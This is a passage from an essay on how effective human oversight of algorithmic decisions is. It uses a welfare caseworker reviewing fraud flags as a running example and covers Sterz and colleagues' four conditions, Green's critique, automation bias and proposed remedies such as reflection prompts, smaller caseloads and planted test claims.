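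Politicians have called for human control in much broader terms. On November 30, 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Earlier that month, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) noted that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement. The words "control" and "involved" don't specify how much time a person gets or what she has to know about the people affected. For example, the Israeli officer was involved in every decision, though he said he spent about 20 seconds on each target.

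### Four conditions for effective oversight

Oversight protects the mother only if the caseworker notices what a suspension would do to the family, feels answerable for it and can prevent it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) give a similar but more formal list in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They assume that oversight is mainly meant to reduce risk, and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions.

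| Condition | What the overseer has | A caseworker who lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | An available action that makes a real difference | Has no button for continuing the payments |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the situation, the risk and how to avert it | Hasn't read the hospital letter |
| Self-control | The ability to choose an action and carry it out | Has checked flags for six hours and can't concentrate |
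| Fitting intentions | The intention to reduce the risk | Mainly wants to meet a savings target |

In their view, anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for what happens. The fourth is separate because a responsible person can still want the wrong thing. For example, a racist who oversees a program that ranks university applicants could use her power and knowledge to overrule it whenever it ranks people of color highly.

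Moral perception belongs mostly under epistemic access, which Sterz and colleagues say may include knowledge of "normative, social, or cultural domains". They think feeling accountable can make an overseer more attentive, though feeling responsible is not one of the conditions. They add that feeling accountable can backfire if she has to file a report every time she overrides the program, because following the program is then safer.

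The conditions can be criticized as vague because Sterz and colleagues never say how much knowledge is enough, so an office can claim that its caseworkers have enough. They reply that the vagueness is deliberate, since a factory robot and an admissions program call for different kinds of knowledge, but they concede that the AI Act is open to the same criticism. They call the Act's list a loose collection of items. It is very specific about a stop button but vague about understanding the system, and it doesn't mention the system's input. In the benefits office, the input includes the payroll record that caused the flag, and a caseworker who can't check that record may be unable to tell that the flag is wrong.

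### Green's case against relying on overseers

Ben Green, who ran the experiment on bail and loans with Chen, doubts that people can do what these laws expect of them. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machine, 14 emphasized human discretion, and 7 required human input to be "meaningful". His argument runs roughly as follows:

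1. These policies let governments use risky algorithms because a person oversees them.
2. People can't reliably oversee algorithms.
3. So the policies make flawed algorithms look safe without making them safe.
4. When an algorithm does harm, its overseer takes the blame instead of the officials who chose it and the company that sold it.

For the second step, Green cites research in which London police judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Other studies found that automation bias persists despite training and explicit instructions to check the machine. Explaining an algorithm's output can even increase people's trust in it when it is wrong. Green sees a deeper difficulty in that an agency usually buys an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff, and then asks the same staff to check its predictions.

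Green's main example of the third step is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that he would have received the same one without the score. Green objects that a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences, and that judges have no reason to look at it if it isn't allowed to change any.

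The fourth step resembles Elish's moral crumple zone. Detroit police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The police chief and the companies behind the system blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time.

Sterz and colleagues consider the evidence mixed and warn against rejecting human oversight entirely. They cite the child welfare workers in Allegheny County who often noticed when a score was wrong. More recent evidence also somewhat favors human overseers. In the Dane County trial, researchers estimated that the judge made fewer mistakes than the tool would have made alone.

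Much of Green's evidence also concerns how accurately people predict. Like the research on bail judges' overrides, it does not account for the value of mercy, one of the main reasons to want a human overseer. Green could answer that people who see a risk score would struggle to supply the values an algorithm lacks, and his experiment with Chen provides some support for this.

Green, who does not want to leave decisions to machines, proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency justify in writing why it suits the decision, with evidence that staff can oversee it, and then obtain public approval. This puts the burden on the people who choose the system. It would also give the four conditions a practical use, because an agency would have to show that its caseworkers meet them. But institutions can fail at oversight too, as when Australia's Cabinet considered the Robodebt proposal without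 learning that the scheme might be unlawful.

### A reviewer's day

We can use invented numbers to estimate how much protection a caseworker provides. Suppose she reviews 20 flagged claims an hour for eight hours, or 160 a day. She has three minutes for each claim, which is 4.5 seconds per page for a 40-page file. If one flag in five is wrong, 32 of the 160 families have done nothing to justify a suspension.

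Suppose she catches a quarter of the wrong flags. This is the share of pilots who resisted a bad recommendation in a 1992 simulator study described by Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* An automated checklist told the pilots to shut down the wrong engine during a fire, and 75 percent obeyed, compared with 25 percent who made the same mistake with a traditional checklist. The number of families she wrongly suspends is then

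flags × share wrong × (1 − share caught) = 160 × 0.20 × 0.75 = 24

She has protected 8 families and harmed 24. At that rate, she would wrongly suspend 5,280 families over a working year of 220 days. The table shows what three changes could achieve on one day.

| Change | Wrong flags | Caught | Families wrongly suspended |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 8 | 24 |
| A second caseworker also checks every flag, and both must agree to suspend | 32 | 14 | 18 |
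| A second caseworker takes half the flags, and with twice the time each catches half the wrong ones | 32 | 16 | 16 |
| The program produces half as many wrong flags | 16 | 4 | 12 |

The second row resembles the AI Act's rule for biometric matches. It assumes the two caseworkers make mistakes independently, which is optimistic because both see the same flag and each may count on the other to read the file. The third row assumes extra time doubles the share they catch, but nobody knows whether it would.

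Improving the program helps most in this example. Sterz and colleagues point out that people watch a reliable machine less carefully, so she might catch a smaller share of its mistakes once the program improves. But even if she caught none, she would wrongly suspend 16 families, no more than the two caseworkers who share the work. This supports Green's view that an agency should fix a bad algorithm before relying on people to correct it.

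The calculation leaves out families whose flags are correct. Some of the other 128 may have received a small overpayment by mistake and be unable to go without money for several weeks. A better fraud program would still flag them, and a caseworker who looked only for wrong flags would suspend their payments. Protecting these families depends on the caseworker's moral perception, because their flags contain no factual error.

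### Giving overseers a real choice

Some remedies help a caseworker catch wrong flags, others help her notice hardship, and a few only let her act on what she has noticed.

Giving the overseer a real choice belongs in the last group. In the drone oversight experiment, people with only one available action felt less responsible but made the best decisions, so a wider choice can reduce accuracy. *Don't blame me* concludes that the right design depends on why the human is there. An overseer whose job is to prevent ethically bad outcomes has to understand the situation and be able to change the result, but this may matter less if she is there only to improve performance. A third button, "keep paying and phone the mother", would let the caseworker act on the letter, though it would not make her more perceptive.

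### Judging before seeing the recommendation

An office could have the caseworker read the file and record her own view before the program shows its score. Sterz and colleagues explain that a high score makes people selectively notice whatever fits it. In research they cite, making people think about a case for a while partly countered this effect, but people liked the system less. Green also considers the approach promising.

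Reading about a hospital before seeing the algorithm's output helps the overseer with both accuracy and perception, because nothing has yet prompted her to look for fraud. But she may not stick to what she noticed. In Holbrook and colleagues' drone-strike simulations, participants gave their own answer first and still changed it in more than half of the cases where the robot disagreed.

Hiding the program's flag from the caseworker is also difficult in practice in a fraud office, where a file usually reaches her because the program flagged it. The office would have to mix in unflagged files. If these made up half of her files, she would have to read twice as many to review the same number of flagged ones.

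### Reflection machines and other friction

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two kinds of automation bias. In the weak kind, which they associate with negligence, a person follows the machine without looking at evidence she could easily have checked, as when a caseworker never opens the hospital letter. In the strong kind, she sees the evidence and follows the machine anyway. A caseworker who reads the letter but suspends the payments because she assumes the program is right may have perfectly good moral perception.

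They recommend two tools that deliberately slow people down. A reflection machine presents questions that challenge the decision maker's reasoning instead of offering an answer. One question might be, "What could explain this mismatch if the mother has done nothing wrong?" A defeater is information that undermines the recommendation, such as an on-screen note that the program has no access to hospital records.

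Jovchevski and colleagues expect these tools to reduce both kinds of bias, but they base this on philosophical argument rather than a trial. The effect on perception would probably depend on the wording. A question about the mother's circumstances could prompt the caseworker to reread the file, while a warning that payroll data are often late would mainly help her catch wrong flags. She might also start typing the same answer every time. If each question took 30 seconds, 160 of them would take 80 minutes of her day and leave two and a half minutes for each file.

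### Hearing the affected person

The right to human intervention under Article 22 usually helps people only after a decision. Green argues that they have to request it when they have already been harmed, and that many lack the knowledge or means to do so. The office could instead phone every family before suspending a payment.

A call would improve accuracy by giving the caseworker facts, such as why the mother swapped her shifts. It might also make the caseworker more aware of what the family would go through, but the evidence for that is weaker. On accuracy, officers before Robodebt resolved mismatches by asking employers, and false debts multiplied when they stopped. On awareness, Lee and colleagues found no overall difference between the advice people gave face to face and by video, and a phone call conveys even less of a person than video does.

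Bloom's case against empathy implies a risk of favoring people who explain themselves well. Asking everyone the same few questions would reduce that risk. The greater obstacle is time, since 160 five-minute calls would take more than 13 hours.

### Smaller caseloads and better jobs

Most of these remedies take time, so they depend on smaller caseloads. Sterz and colleagues list time pressure as a threat both to what an overseer knows and to what she can do. Jovchevski and colleagues add that mistakes made under an unreasonable workload are not automation bias. They describe approving targets within seconds as wrongful use or malicious misuse of the system. By the same reasoning, an office that gives a caseworker three minutes to read forty pages can't fairly blame automation bias when she misses the letter.

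But more time doesn't guarantee more attention. Checking flags all day is dull, and Sterz and colleagues doubt that a normal person can stay attentive if the job is uneventful enough. They also mention that people in badly designed jobs may override a system just to feel needed. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), based on workshops about designing oversight work, recommends giving overseers autonomy, stimulating tasks and a sense that their contribution is meaningful. For instance, a caseworker could handle some claims from start to finish and check flags for only part of the day.

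The caseworker's goals also matter. If she must both recover money and protect families from wrongful suspensions, the two duties conflict. An office could give the second duty to someone without a savings target. Smaller caseloads and better jobs could improve both her accuracy and her moral perception of the families, depending on how she uses her time.

### Moral exercises

Training can also target moral perception directly. *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems* (Crafa and Scantamburlo, 2025) reports three pilot studies of a group exercise inspired by how early monastic communities made decisions. Participants read about an AI system and privately write down its risks and their recommendations. They then sit in a circle and take turns reading a recommendation aloud, without comment, while the others write it down as faithfully as they can. Finally, each participant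 picks a recommendation by someone else that seems important.

The first pilot took half a day and involved 13 employees of a digital services company in Milan, who discussed an AI assistant that their company was developing. The others lasted 90 minutes and involved 20 people at an AI ethics workshop and 15 students, who discussed AI tutors. Only the employees filled in a questionnaire. They rated how far the exercise had stimulated ethical reflection at an average of 4.2 on a five-point scale. All of them fully agreed that practicing their moral abilities was useful in their profession.

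Listening closely to another person without preparing a reply is quite similar to what Murdoch meant by attention, so this exercise targets moral perception more directly than the other remedies do. But it has some of the weakest evidence. The pilots had no comparison group, the researchers moderated the sessions themselves, and they acknowledge that the effect on participants is hard to measure. Enjoying the exercise does not show that someone will notice a person in need months later. Participants also discussed AI systems in general and made no decisions about individual people.

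The workshop participants tended to use stock phrases such as "human in the loop". Crafa and Scantamburlo interpret this as a sign that the participants were less engaged than the employees, whose own work was at stake. One student working alone would have prioritized sustainability, but the group settled on shared concerns such as privacy, so a group can lose sight of something that one member noticed. Many participants also reduced what they heard to keywords, despite being told to write it down faithfully. Researchers could measure attention by comparing such notes with what people had read aloud, before and after several months of practice.

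*Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) describes a three-hour training session in which participants first use a checklist to identify the ethical issues in a realistic case. The session is for engineers, policymakers and members of ethics committees, who assess whole projects. A version for caseworkers would have to use claimants' files, and a checklist might teach them to look only for the hardships it lists.

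### Testing whether oversight works

The rate at which caseworkers override the program is the easiest thing for an inspector to measure. Green reports that official guidance treats very frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that the decision is really automated. If the caseworker with 160 flags a day never overrides a correct one, she overrides 8, or 5 percent. Suppose a colleague knows that a fifth of the flags are wrong and so overrides 32 at random. Her override rate looks ideal, but on average she catches only 6 or 7 of the wrong flags and wrongly suspends about 26 families, compared with the first caseworker's 24.

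Records of each decision are more useful. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on the European Commission's Futurium forum, distinguishes recording that oversight took place from showing what it looked like at the moment of decision. An office could record whether the caseworker saw the score before the file, which pages she opened and how long she spent on them. These records could prove that she did not read the letter, but not that she understood it.

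To find out whether she understood it, the office could plant invented claims among the real ones, like those that could test Vallor's thesis. Airport security software similarly inserts images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. Some of the invented claims would carry a wrong flag that a careful reader could detect, to test accuracy. Others would carry a correct flag, and to test moral perception, half the caseworkers would also get a letter showing that a suspension would do serious harm. If caseworkers suspended payments equally often with and without the letter, their review would not help families like this one.

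If an office planted 100 wrong flags and its overseers caught 25, it could be fairly confident that the true catch rate was between about 17 and 33 percent. Sterz and colleagues expect that courts will have to decide what "effective" oversight means under Article 14, and a measured catch rate would help a judge more than a training certificate would.

The result would also help the office find families it had already harmed. If caseworkers catch a quarter of the planted wrong flags, and these are about as hard to spot as real errors, they miss roughly three real errors for each one they catch. An office that correctly reversed 8 flags in a day could infer that about 24 other families had wrongly lost their payments, and reopen that day's files to look for them.
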